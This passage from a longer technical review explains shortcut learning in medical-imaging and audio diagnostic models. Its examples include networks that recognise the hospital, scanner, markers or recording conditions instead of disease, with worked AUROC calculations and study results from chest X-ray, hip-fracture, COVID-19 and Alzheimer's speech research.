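Each single-hospital network did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. Neither did clearly worse in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95 percent interval for the NIH network there, 0.644 to 0.807, is consistent with either no loss or a large one. The network trained on both hospitals fell from 0.931 on its internal test to 0.815 in Indiana, a drop too large to attribute to chance.

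The patients and labels differed along with the equipment. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The losses in performance between the NIH and Mount Sinai therefore have several causes, as did the first Epic sepsis result.

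The combined network scored 0.931 when the researchers mixed the two hospitals' test patients, but only 0.733 on the NIH patients and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients when they were tested separately. Within each hospital it was about as good as the network trained there, so the second dataset had added almost nothing to its ability to tell patients with pneumonia from those without it. The weaker performance within each hospital would matter considerably in a screening programme. With the threshold set on each test set to catch 95 percent of pneumonia cases, the combined network correctly cleared 71 percent of the patients without pneumonia in the mixed set, but only 45 percent at Mount Sinai and 23 percent at both the NIH and Indiana.

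### Why the hospital alone predicts pneumonia

AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with pneumonia and one without, in which the program ranks the patient with pneumonia higher. A tie counts as half. Suppose a program ignores the images, gives everyone from the same hospital the same score, and ranks the hospital with the higher rate of pneumonia above the other. Let a be the share of patients with pneumonia who come from the high-prevalence hospital, and b the share of patients without pneumonia who come from it. There are four kinds of pair, depending on which hospital each patient comes from.

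| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Share of pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-prevalence hospital | Low-prevalence hospital | a(1 − b) | 1 |
| High-prevalence hospital | High-prevalence hospital | ab | ½ |
| Low-prevalence hospital | Low-prevalence hospital | (1 − a)(1 − b) | ½ |
| Low-prevalence hospital | High-prevalence hospital | (1 − a)b | 0 |

Multiplying each share by its score and adding gives

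AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (1 + a − b) ÷ 2

When the two hospitals have the same prevalence, a equals b and the result is 0.5, the same as guessing. The result is 1.0 when all the ill patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other, and some covid-19 X-ray datasets from 2020 came close to this split.

The mixed test set had 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 22,062 NIH images. At the published prevalences, about 2,870 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai's share of the pneumonia images, a, is therefore 2,870 ÷ 3,135, or 0.915, and its share of the other images, b, is 5,520 ÷ 27,320, or 0.202. The formula gives 0.857. Zech and colleagues ranked the actual test images by hospital alone and report 0.861. The two figures probably differ because the published prevalences describe the whole datasets rather than the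 test patients. Ranking by hospital, without using the X-rays, thus scores higher on the mixed set than any of the three networks scored within a single hospital.

The same pairs account for the AUROC of 0.931. In 73 percent of them, the ill patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A network that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would order all of these correctly. If it also ranked patients within each hospital as accurately as the combined network did, its AUROC on the mixture would be about 0.93.

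This arithmetic does not prove that the combined network worked that way. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that prevalence differed between the two hospitals, yet its AUROC was also higher on the mixture (0.862) than at either hospital. It must have generally given Mount Sinai patients higher scores, perhaps because they were older and sicker. The arithmetic does show that an AUROC from pooled hospitals with unequal prevalence is weak evidence of how well a network diagnoses disease. Researchers who pool such data should also report the AUROC within each hospital.

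### Encoding the hospital and using it

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95 percent), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98 percent) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6 percent). One strong cue was the metal marker that technicians place near the edge of the picture to show left and right. Covering the markers would not have hidden the hospital, because many other parts of the image also identified it. When the researchers divided each image in a sample of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough on its own to identify the NIH with at least 95 percent certainty. They suspect the cause is subtle differences in how the hospitals acquired, processed or compressed the images.

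This result comes from a network whose only task was to name the hospital, and a network trained to detect pneumonia might ignore the same information. A network encodes the hospital if someone can identify it from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, but it uses the hospital only if that information changes its diagnosis.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, show that finding the hospital encoded in a network is weak evidence that the network uses it to predict disease. They trained disease networks on four public chest X-ray datasets: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, ChestX-ray14 from the NIH and PadChest from Spain. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's activations to identify the hospital. It succeeded almost perfectly with every network, and it could also distinguish hospitals whose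 images that network had never seen. The same activations gave only 70 to 80 percent accuracy for disease. Even networks trained on a single hospital's images encoded the hospital, although this information could not have helped them during training.

To test whether networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, each with 10,000 from the NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and an overall pneumonia prevalence of about 5 percent. They varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals and kept the rest as constant as they could. They trained a network on each group and tested it on held-out patients from the same group and on the Indiana patients. The "hospital alone" column comes from the formula above.

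| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC from hospital alone | Internal AUROC | Indiana AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal AUROC rose both when pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai and when it was more common at the NIH, so each network had learned which hospital had more pneumonia in its own training data and used that to make its predictions. If the networks had ignored the hospital, the internal AUROC should have stayed near 0.74. It should have risen in the first case and fallen in the second if they had always given Mount Sinai patients higher scores, whatever their training data.

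None of the gain carried over to Indiana, where the balanced network had the highest AUROC. It is uncertain how much the shortcut reduced performance there, because the confidence intervals for the lowest Indiana result (0.641, interval 0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced network (interval 0.645 to 0.819) overlap. The experiment also does not show which cue identified the hospital. It could have been the marker, the file processing or the patients' age.

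### Different scanners in one hospital system

A network trained at a single hospital can have the same problem, because departments may use different equipment for different patients. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable Mount Sinai X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. The wards used Konica Minolta devices and the emergency department used Fujifilm devices. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with the greyscale inverted, so air looked white instead of black. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked through the images.

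Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1 percent of images compared with 32.8 percent in the emergency department. A network could exploit that difference but would gain very little. With about 28,800 ward images and 2,200 emergency images, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.51 for predicting pneumonia from the department alone. Perfect recognition of the recording site can harm a diagnostic model only to the extent that disease prevalence differs between sites.

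Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied hip X-rays from the same hospital system in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. As mentioned earlier, their fracture model did no better than chance once the comparison patients were similar enough. Their 23,602 images came from 12 devices, and 3 percent were of patients with a fracture. From the image alone, they tried to predict fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case. All 20 predictions were better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

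The researchers then paired each of the 207 fracture images in the test set with the most similar fracture-free image. Matching on age and sex alone left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.76, so the usual demographic check would not have revealed the problem. The AUROC fell clearly only when they also matched on the other patient and hospital variables. A model given only hospital variables reached an AUROC of 0.89.

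The model's design probably made it more dependent on the scanner than it needed to be. Badgeley and colleagues took a network pretrained on everyday photographs, condensed its output for each X-ray to ten numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to them. In eight of the ten, the model of scanner used explained more of the variation than any other variable, so little information about the bone may have been left to learn from. Compton and colleagues point out that the images clustered by scanner even in an untrained network with random weights.

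A hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues developed on emergency patients in Adelaide passed the same test, with an AUROC that stayed at 0.99 after matching. It had about twice as many training images as the Mount Sinai model, 12 percent of them with fractures, and more careful labels. It also cropped the image to the hip joint before looking for a fracture and kept that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas the Mount Sinai model shrank the whole image to 299 by 299. The Adelaide data recorded fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier to pass, but the result still shows that a network does not have to rely on the scanner when the disease is clearly visible.

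Some of the information the Mount Sinai model used, such as age or a recent fall, is legitimate evidence of a fracture. But a doctor who reads the model's output already knows the patient's age and history and may count them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with a formula that treated the image score and the patient's details as independent evidence. The formula's AUROC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that had learned from both together.

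### When a second hospital's data make a network worse

Developers often respond to a poor external result by adding data from more hospitals. This may have worked in Zech and colleagues' study, where the combined network had the highest AUROC in Indiana (0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital networks), but the wide confidence intervals make this uncertain. Compton and colleagues tested the strategy with their four datasets and nine labels, eight for a particular disease or any disease and one for a normal image. They trained one network on a single hospital and another on that hospital plus a second, then tested both networks at both hospitals, which gave 108 comparisons.

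The researchers divided the test patients into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. This measure exposes failures that an average can hide, such as a network missing most of the ill patients at one hospital. Adding training images from the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43 percent, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When the researchers kept the total number of training images constant, it fell in 51 percent.

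Compton and colleagues attribute the falls to the link that pooling creates between hospital and disease. Suppose a disease is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B. A network that labels every patient from A as ill and every patient from B as healthy will be right about A's ill patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong about the rest. If pooling pushes a network towards this shortcut, accuracy should rise in the first two groups and fall among A's healthy patients and B's ill ones. Learning to recognise the disease better should not lower accuracy in any group. The predicted pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which pooling did harm.

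This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital's identity, but accuracy is an imperfect measure because it depends on the threshold as well as on how well a network ranks patients. Many of these networks performed poorly at the chosen threshold. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 0.16. Some of the harm might have disappeared if the researchers had set a separate threshold for each hospital.

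The harm also varied by disease. Extra data almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart, which is comparatively easy to see, but often worsened detection of pneumonia, which is harder. For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was much less common at the added hospital than at the original one.

One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the low-prevalence hospital until prevalence is the same at both. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm, but the balanced network beat the one trained at a single hospital in only 33 of those 45. Where plain pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 comparisons, probably because it discarded useful images. When the researchers held the amount of data constant, balanced pooling did worse than a single hospital in 16 percent of comparisons, down from 27 percent.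 Balancing is therefore worth trying when prevalence differs widely, if enough images remain.

### Seven networks on four public datasets

Most of this work used one or two network designs, so it could not rule out that a newer design would avoid the problem. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven designs on each of the same four datasets and tested every network on all four. They used only X-rays taken from back to front, since the direction of the beam also changes the image, and averaged the AUROC over five diseases and a "no finding" label. Each cell shows the lowest and highest average among the seven designs.

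| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

No network design was reliable on external data. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets mattered more than the network. The CheXpert column fits that conclusion, because every network trained on other data did badly, but the PadChest column does not. On PadChest, a ResNet50 trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.84 and a DenseNet161 scored 0.49, although the two performed almost equally well on MIMIC-CXR. The researchers used a single random seed, so some of this variation may come from chance in training. PadChest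 also had only 48 images with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which leaves about five for the test set, and that disease counts for a sixth of the average.

The losses are much larger than those of 2018. The NIH network in Zech and colleagues' study lost 0.055 at Mount Sinai, whereas the seven networks trained on ChestX-ray14, which comes from the same NIH centre, lost between 0.23 and 0.41 on MIMIC-CXR. Label errors may explain part of this. Two radiologists who reviewed a sample of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images often disagreed with the published labels. In one MIMIC-CXR case, a doctor had a lymphoma patient checked for pneumonia and the radiologist found none, but the labelling program recorded pneumonia because the report contained the word. But labelling cannot be the whole explanation, because MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert used the same program and networks still transferred badly between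 them.

Fixed thresholds made the problem worse. Rafferty and Rajan chose each threshold on the training dataset and left it unchanged, as a hospital installing a finished product might. The ResNet50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had 81 percent sensitivity and 76 percent specificity on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, it had 99.9 percent sensitivity and 0.1 percent specificity, so it flagged almost everyone for every condition.

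Rafferty and Rajan also trained a classifier that identified the dataset an image came from with nearly perfect accuracy. One possible reason is how the image files were saved. Compton and colleagues found that a network could separate MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert images from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest images with 99.6 percent accuracy using only the central 8 by 8 pixels. The first two datasets came as JPEG files and the other two as PNG files, so the network may have detected traces of compression.

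Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove such cues by converting 100,000 images from each of the four datasets to JPEG with the same compression setting and resizing them to the same dimensions. They then removed progressively more of each image and trained networks to name the dataset from what was left. Random guessing would give an F1 of about 25 percent.

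| What remained of the image | F1 of the best network |
|---|---|
| The lung area, with the upper corners blacked out | 99.3% |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0% |
| A map of the organs, without their texture | 86.6% |
| Thin outlines of the organs | 88.6% |

The outlines contain no greyscale, markers or text, but they still show the size, shape and position of the organs, which depend on the patients' age, sex and illnesses and on how technicians positioned the patients. The program that drew the outlines may also have made different errors on each dataset. A successful dataset-identity test therefore doesn't prove that the equipment differed. Researchers have since applied the test to EEG, and *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) applied it to three sets of mammograms that were preprocessed identically. Identical preprocessing rules out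 one source of difference, but the images still reflect each dataset's case mix.

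## COVID-19 models and the theory of shortcuts, 2020 to 2024

In early 2020, few hospitals had released X-rays of covid-19 patients, so developers took their positive images from a public GitHub collection of pictures from scientific papers and websites. They took their negative images from an older archive such as ChestX-ray14. This accidentally tied diagnosis to image source even more closely than in the experiment by Zech and colleagues, who had deliberately selected patients to make pneumonia about a hundred times more common at one hospital than at another.

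When images of sick and healthy people come from different sources, any systematic difference between the sources also separates the sick from the healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this near worst-case confounding. A program that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of nearly 1.0. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system trained on such data can "just learn to recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

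*Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) describes two of the most cited COVID-19 models, whose papers each have more than 2,000 citations. DarkCovidNet had a reported accuracy of 98.8 percent with 127 COVID-19 images, and COVID-Net had 93.3 percent with 358.

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose covid-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 papers from January to early October 2020, of which 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. They judged none of the models in these 61 papers fit for clinical use. Forty-seven papers reported only internal validation. Thirteen reported external validation, but one of those used test data already in its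 training set.

Sixteen of the 61 papers used the same pneumonia X-rays as a control group, usually without mentioning that the patients were children aged one to five. A model can separate these images from those of adults with covid-19 by recognising children. Other developers used what Roberts and colleagues call "Frankenstein datasets", which are assembled from existing datasets and released under new names. One combined several datasets without its makers noticing that one of them already contained another. Developers who use these can unknowingly test a model on its own training images.

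The reviewers assessed written reports and did not run the models, so their count doesn't show how many relied on shortcuts. They also excluded several good papers for poor documentation. They cite one direct test, in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify the source dataset with an AUROC of at least 0.92 and predict a covid-19 diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.68.

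### Half the performance lost on other hospitals' images

DeGrave and colleagues recreated a typical COVID-19 model and tested it on images from other sources. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They assembled Dataset I by combining unrelated sources, as was common practice. For Dataset II, they chose two sources from the Valencia region of Spain, both published by the same research team, and expected fewer shortcuts.

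| | Dataset I | Dataset II |
|---|---|---|
| Negative source | ChestX-ray14, one US hospital | PadChest, one hospital in Valencia |
| Positive source | GitHub-COVID, papers and websites | BIMCV-COVID-19+, several hospitals in the Valencia region |
| Images in negative source | 112,120 | 96,270 |
| Images in positive source | 408 (312 with covid-19) | 1,596 |
| Front-to-back images, negative source | 40% | 4.7% |
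| Front-to-back images, positive source | 26% | 58% |
| AUROC of networks trained here, internal test | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUROC of the same networks on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The researchers trained a common convolutional network five times on each dataset, with a different random split of the patients each time, and the table gives the average AUROC. Guessing scores 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the networks trained on Dataset I lost 47 percent of their advantage over chance when tested on Dataset II, and those trained on Dataset II lost 60 percent when tested on Dataset I.

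DeGrave and colleagues then looked for other explanations. Two simpler models also performed worse on outside data, so the size of the network was not the cause. The labels might also have meant different things in different datasets. An X-ray in a scientific paper probably shows clear signs of covid-19, whereas the Valencia positives came from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had normal lungs. When the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of the disease, the external AUROC of the networks trained there rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which is less than the variation between training runs. Different labelling is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the patients may still have differed in other ways, such as disease severity.

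### Markers, image edges and shoulders

The researchers used three methods to find out what the networks relied on. The first was the saliency map, which scores each pixel by its influence on the output. Their version, Expected Gradients, starts from a reference image x′, changes it gradually into the image of interest x, and measures how sensitive the network's output f is to pixel i along the way:

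φᵢ(x) = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ

The average covers values of α between 0 and 1 and many reference images, which here are COVID-negative images from the training set. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the references and the model's output is sensitive to it.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the left-right markers, the arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-19 image, the most important areas were the bottom corners, outside the lungs. Radiologists don't normally use these areas to diagnose COVID-19.

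A saliency map shows which pixels matter, but not what about them matters. The second method therefore used generative networks to convert negative images into positive-looking ones and vice versa. During training, another network classified images as real or converted, and the generators improved until it could no longer do so reliably. Training also penalized differences between an original image and the same image after it had been converted and converted back, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

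The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as real disease or its absence would. They also added or removed markers and annotations and changed the brightness of the image borders. When the researchers gave the converted images to the diagnostic networks, the AUROC against the original labels fell from 0.99 to 0.14 or less, so the networks usually gave the opposite diagnosis. The generators had evidently changed the features the networks used, but because they changed the lungs and the markers together, this test could not show how much the networks relied on each.

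The researchers edited X-rays by hand to see how the model's predictions changed. In one pair, one positive for covid-19 and one negative, they swapped only the left-right markers. The predicted log-odds of covid-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to even odds. For the positive image they fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99 percent. Both changes were larger than almost all the changes from swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The shoulders also sat higher in the covid-19 images. Copying a negative patient's shoulders into the top corners of the image raised the log-odds from −11.24 to −4.77.

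These edits show that the networks used the markers and the patient's position rather than merely encoding them. But the edits involved only a few images, so they don't show how often a marker determined the diagnosis.

### Why a dataset from one region did not help

Dataset II still took its positive and negative images from different places. The negative images, from PadChest, came from one hospital, while the COVID-19 images came from several, in different years. The X-ray beam also passed from front to back in 58 percent of the images from the positive source, but in only 4.7 percent of those from the negative source. Staff use this view for patients who are too ill to stand for the usual one. Ranking patients by beam direction alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77 on Dataset II, by the formula used earlier for ranking by hospital. In Dataset I, the front-to-back view was less common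 in the positive source, so the same rule would score about 0.43, worse than guessing. DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much this reversal contributed to the drop, but Dataset II shows that sources from one region can still differ in ways that predict the diagnosis.

DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that each institution in a study should collect both positive and negative cases. They found that changing the data mattered much more than changing the network's design. A later paper, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), supports their advice. It describes classifiers that each test for one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. These classifiers could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset on which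 all the classifiers fail can still contain a shortcut that none of them tests for.

Developers can't easily repair a dataset in which each source has only one diagnosis. One popular technique, unsupervised domain adaptation, trains a network so that the source can no longer be identified from its internal activations. If every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the disease.

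External validation can also miss a shortcut that works in both datasets. Networks trained on one of the two datasets could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the beam in the other with an AUROC of about 0.95 or more. In both datasets, women made up a smaller share of the images in the positive source than in the negative source (36 against 44 percent, and 43 against 51 percent). Sex alone would therefore give an AUROC of about 0.54 in each. This small advantage would persist in the external test and look like an ability to detect the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of covid-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they did not measure that share directly.

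These models probably did little direct harm. Imaging Technology News reports evidence that several hospitals installed COVID-Net, though it is unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, because most doctors relied on laboratory tests.

### Pretraining on other chest X-rays

Most developers of covid-19 models had only a few hundred positive images, so they started from networks pretrained on everyday photographs. Haynes and colleagues tested whether pretraining on other chest X-rays would improve results at new hospitals. They trained six networks on a typical early dataset of 184 covid-19 images from the GitHub collection and 5,000 negative images from Stanford. The Stanford images were no larger than 500 by 500 pixels, while some covid-19 images measured up to 3,500 pixels, so the networks could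 have used resolution as a shortcut.

The first external test set combined newer images from the GitHub collection with negative images from Brazil, so it had the same flaw as the training data. The second came from medical institutions in five countries. The third was the cleanest test, with 426 positive and 426 negative images from one hospital in Granada, all from the same period. The researchers also placed a black box over the lungs in the internal test images. The table gives the average AUROC of three training runs.

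| Network | Internal | GitHub and Brazil | Five countries | Granada | Internal, lungs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 0.842 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.989 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.609 | 0.910 |
| Simple network with four convolutional layers | 0.840 | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.761 |
| DenseNet-121 pretrained on photographs | 0.946 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.877 |
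| DenseNet-121 pretrained on photographs, then on NIH chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet-121 pretrained on NIH chest X-rays and a private covid-19 set | 0.881 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.614 |

DarkCovidNet scored perfectly on the internal test but performed close to chance on data from Granada. It also detected COVID-19 fairly well when a box covered the lungs, so it must have used something else in the image. Placing a similar box at random barely changed its score, which was 0.999.

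The fairest comparison is between the DenseNet pretrained only on photographs and the one also pretrained on NIH X-rays, because they had the same design and later COVID-19 training. The X-ray version averaged 0.726 on the three external sets and the photograph version averaged 0.619, although the photograph version did better on the first set. When the lungs were covered, the X-ray version did no better than chance.

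These results suggest that related pretraining makes a network less dependent on shortcuts, but the X-ray version also performed poorly on its internal test. It had learned to recognise pneumonia from the NIH images, and its external results may mostly reflect that skill. Haynes and colleagues measured stability by how little the AUROC varied between test sets, which favours a network that is mediocre everywhere. The last network in the table performed best overall, but its developers had trained it on more than 3,000 additional COVID-19 images, so its advantage can't be attributed to X-ray pretraining alone.

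The covered-lung test also has limits. The box may hide a marker as well as the lungs, and the test cannot detect a shortcut inside the lung area, such as image sharpness. But it takes little effort, and a developer can run it without outside data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) introduces AutoQC, a free tool that checks large X-ray collections before training and suggests images for manual review.

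### Why training favours the easier feature

Around the time of the covid-19 work, Geirhos and colleagues published a more general theory of shortcuts. They sort the rules a network could learn into nested groups. Some rules fit the training data, fewer also work on held-out data from the same source, and fewer still work when conditions change. A shortcut is a rule that works on held-out data from the same source but fails when conditions change. In their toy task, a network could tell stars from moons by shape, by location or, because the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels.

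The rule a network learns depends on its design, its training data, its loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the method of adjusting its weights. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so it could not have used location in the toy task. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, a network tends to learn little more once a simple feature predicts the label. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, also favours simple functions. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) notes that networks tend to learn easier features instead of those that define an object, as long as the easier ones give the right answer.

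A small made-up model shows how this can happen. Let y be +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. A marker on the image has the value y, and a faint shadow in the lungs has the value y ÷ 3. Both are always right, but the shadow has a third of the marker's contrast. The model adds them with weights w₁ and w₂:

score = w₁ × y + w₂ × y ÷ 3

Both weights start at zero. At each step, gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so w₂ stays a third of w₁. The shadow's contribution is w₂ ÷ 3, a ninth of the marker's. The marker therefore supplies 90 percent of the score, although the shadow is just as reliable.

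Each step is also proportional to the remaining error, 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the size of the score in the correct direction. This error falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.05 when m reaches 3. By then learning has almost stopped, and the shadow still contributes little to the score. If a new hospital puts the ill patients' marker on a healthy patient's image, the marker contributes +0.9 of the full score and the shadow −0.1, so the model classifies the patient as ill.

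Geirhos and colleagues accept that strong claims about training are possible only in simple cases, and real networks are more complicated. They also write that networks always learn the easiest solution. This claim is difficult to test unless researchers can define "easy" without looking at what the network learned. The theory does fit the hip-fracture network from Adelaide, which did not need information about the scanner when the fracture was clearly visible.

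### A sign that is right 75 percent of the time and a cue that is right 90 percent

In the last example, both features were perfect. More often, the sign of disease is unreliable and the shortcut improves the internal result. Suppose half of all patients are ill. A disease sign gives the right answer for 75 percent of patients, and a site cue, such as a marker, matches the diagnosis for 90 percent. The two are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones.

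The best way to combine the sign and the cue is to add their log-odds. The sign contributes ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10 when present and −1.10 when absent. The cue contributes ln(0.90 ÷ 0.10) = 2.20 or −2.20.

| Sign | Cue | Log-odds | Predicted risk | Share of ill patients | Share of healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Positive | 3.30 | 96% | 67.5% | 2.5% |
| Absent | Positive | 1.10 | 75% | 22.5% | 7.5% |
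| Present | Negative | −1.10 | 25% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| Absent | Negative | −3.30 | 4% | 2.5% | 67.5% |

When the cue and the disease sign conflict, the cue has more weight in the prediction, so with a threshold of 50 percent the model's yes or no depends entirely on the cue. Comparing every ill patient with every healthy one gives an internal AUROC of 0.945. A model that used only the disease sign would score 0.75, so an internal test would lead developers to choose the model with the shortcut.

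What happens at a new hospital depends on how the cue behaves there.

| Cue at the test hospital | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients, as in training | 0.945 | 90% | 90% |
| Positive on every image | 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| Positive on a random half of images | 0.625 | 50% | 50% |
| Matches the diagnosis for only 10% of patients | 0.145 | 10% | 10% |

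If every image has the positive cue, the model classifies every patient as ill. Its AUROC is still 0.75, because the cue adds the same amount to every score and the ranking depends only on the sign. The hospital could restore 75 percent sensitivity and specificity by subtracting 2.20 from every score. If the cue varies at random, perhaps because the hospital has two machines, it changes the ranking, and adjusting the threshold cannot correct that. A model can therefore have a moderate external AUROC and still give useless diagnoses, and an excellent external AUROC may only mean that the shortcut also works at the second hospital.

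### Underspecification

In this example the wrong model scores higher on the internal test, but in other cases the right and wrong models score equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first posted in 2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data. The made-up marker and shadow are a simple case, since any positive weights on the two would classify every internal test patient correctly. The models would differ only on patients who had the marker without the disease or the disease without the marker.

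D'Amour and colleagues show that models with similar test scores can behave very differently in use, although developers usually treat them as interchangeable. Their examples come from medical imaging, hospital records and genomics. In one, they trained several networks to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values. The networks performed similarly on the standard test but varied much more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Google Research notes that these differences can remain after developers have dealt with known problems such as badly curated data.

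DeGrave and colleagues' covid-19 networks varied more in performance on external data than on internal data. Across five training runs on Dataset I, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 0.006 on the internal test and 0.04 on the external one, almost seven times larger. The runs used different patients as well as different random values, so underspecification may not explain all of the variation. Still, an external result from a single training run may depend partly on luck. Researchers who report external results should train the model several times and give the spread.

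### Silence and coughs

Sound recordings have the same problem. Many studies of speech and Alzheimer's disease use the Pitt corpus, in which people with and without the disease describe a picture. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on only the silent segments of these recordings and detected the disease with nearly 100 percent accuracy. The same methods reached about 80 percent on other datasets and on the Pitt recordings after preprocessing. Differences in background sound between the two groups' recordings are a more likely explanation for the higher accuracy than long pauses, which can be a real symptom of dementia. If pauses were the reason, preprocessing should not have lowered the accuracy so much.

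With covid-19, the misleading cue could come from how researchers recruited people. *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening over simple symptoms checkers* (Coppock et al., 2024) analysed recordings that 67,842 people in the UK made of themselves coughing, breathing out and speaking. Of these participants, 23,514 had tested positive. The participants came from the national testing programme, which many people used because they felt ill, and from a survey that invited people at random. Infected participants were therefore much more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones.

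The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.846, in line with earlier studies that had reported success. When the researchers compared infected people with uninfected people who had similar symptoms and other recorded characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.619. The 95 percent interval, 0.594 to 0.644, excludes the chance value of 0.5, so the recordings may contain a weak sign of the virus itself, or the matching may have missed some difference between the groups. Reported symptoms were more useful for screening than the sound of people's coughs.

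## Tissue slides that carry their laboratory's signature, from 2021

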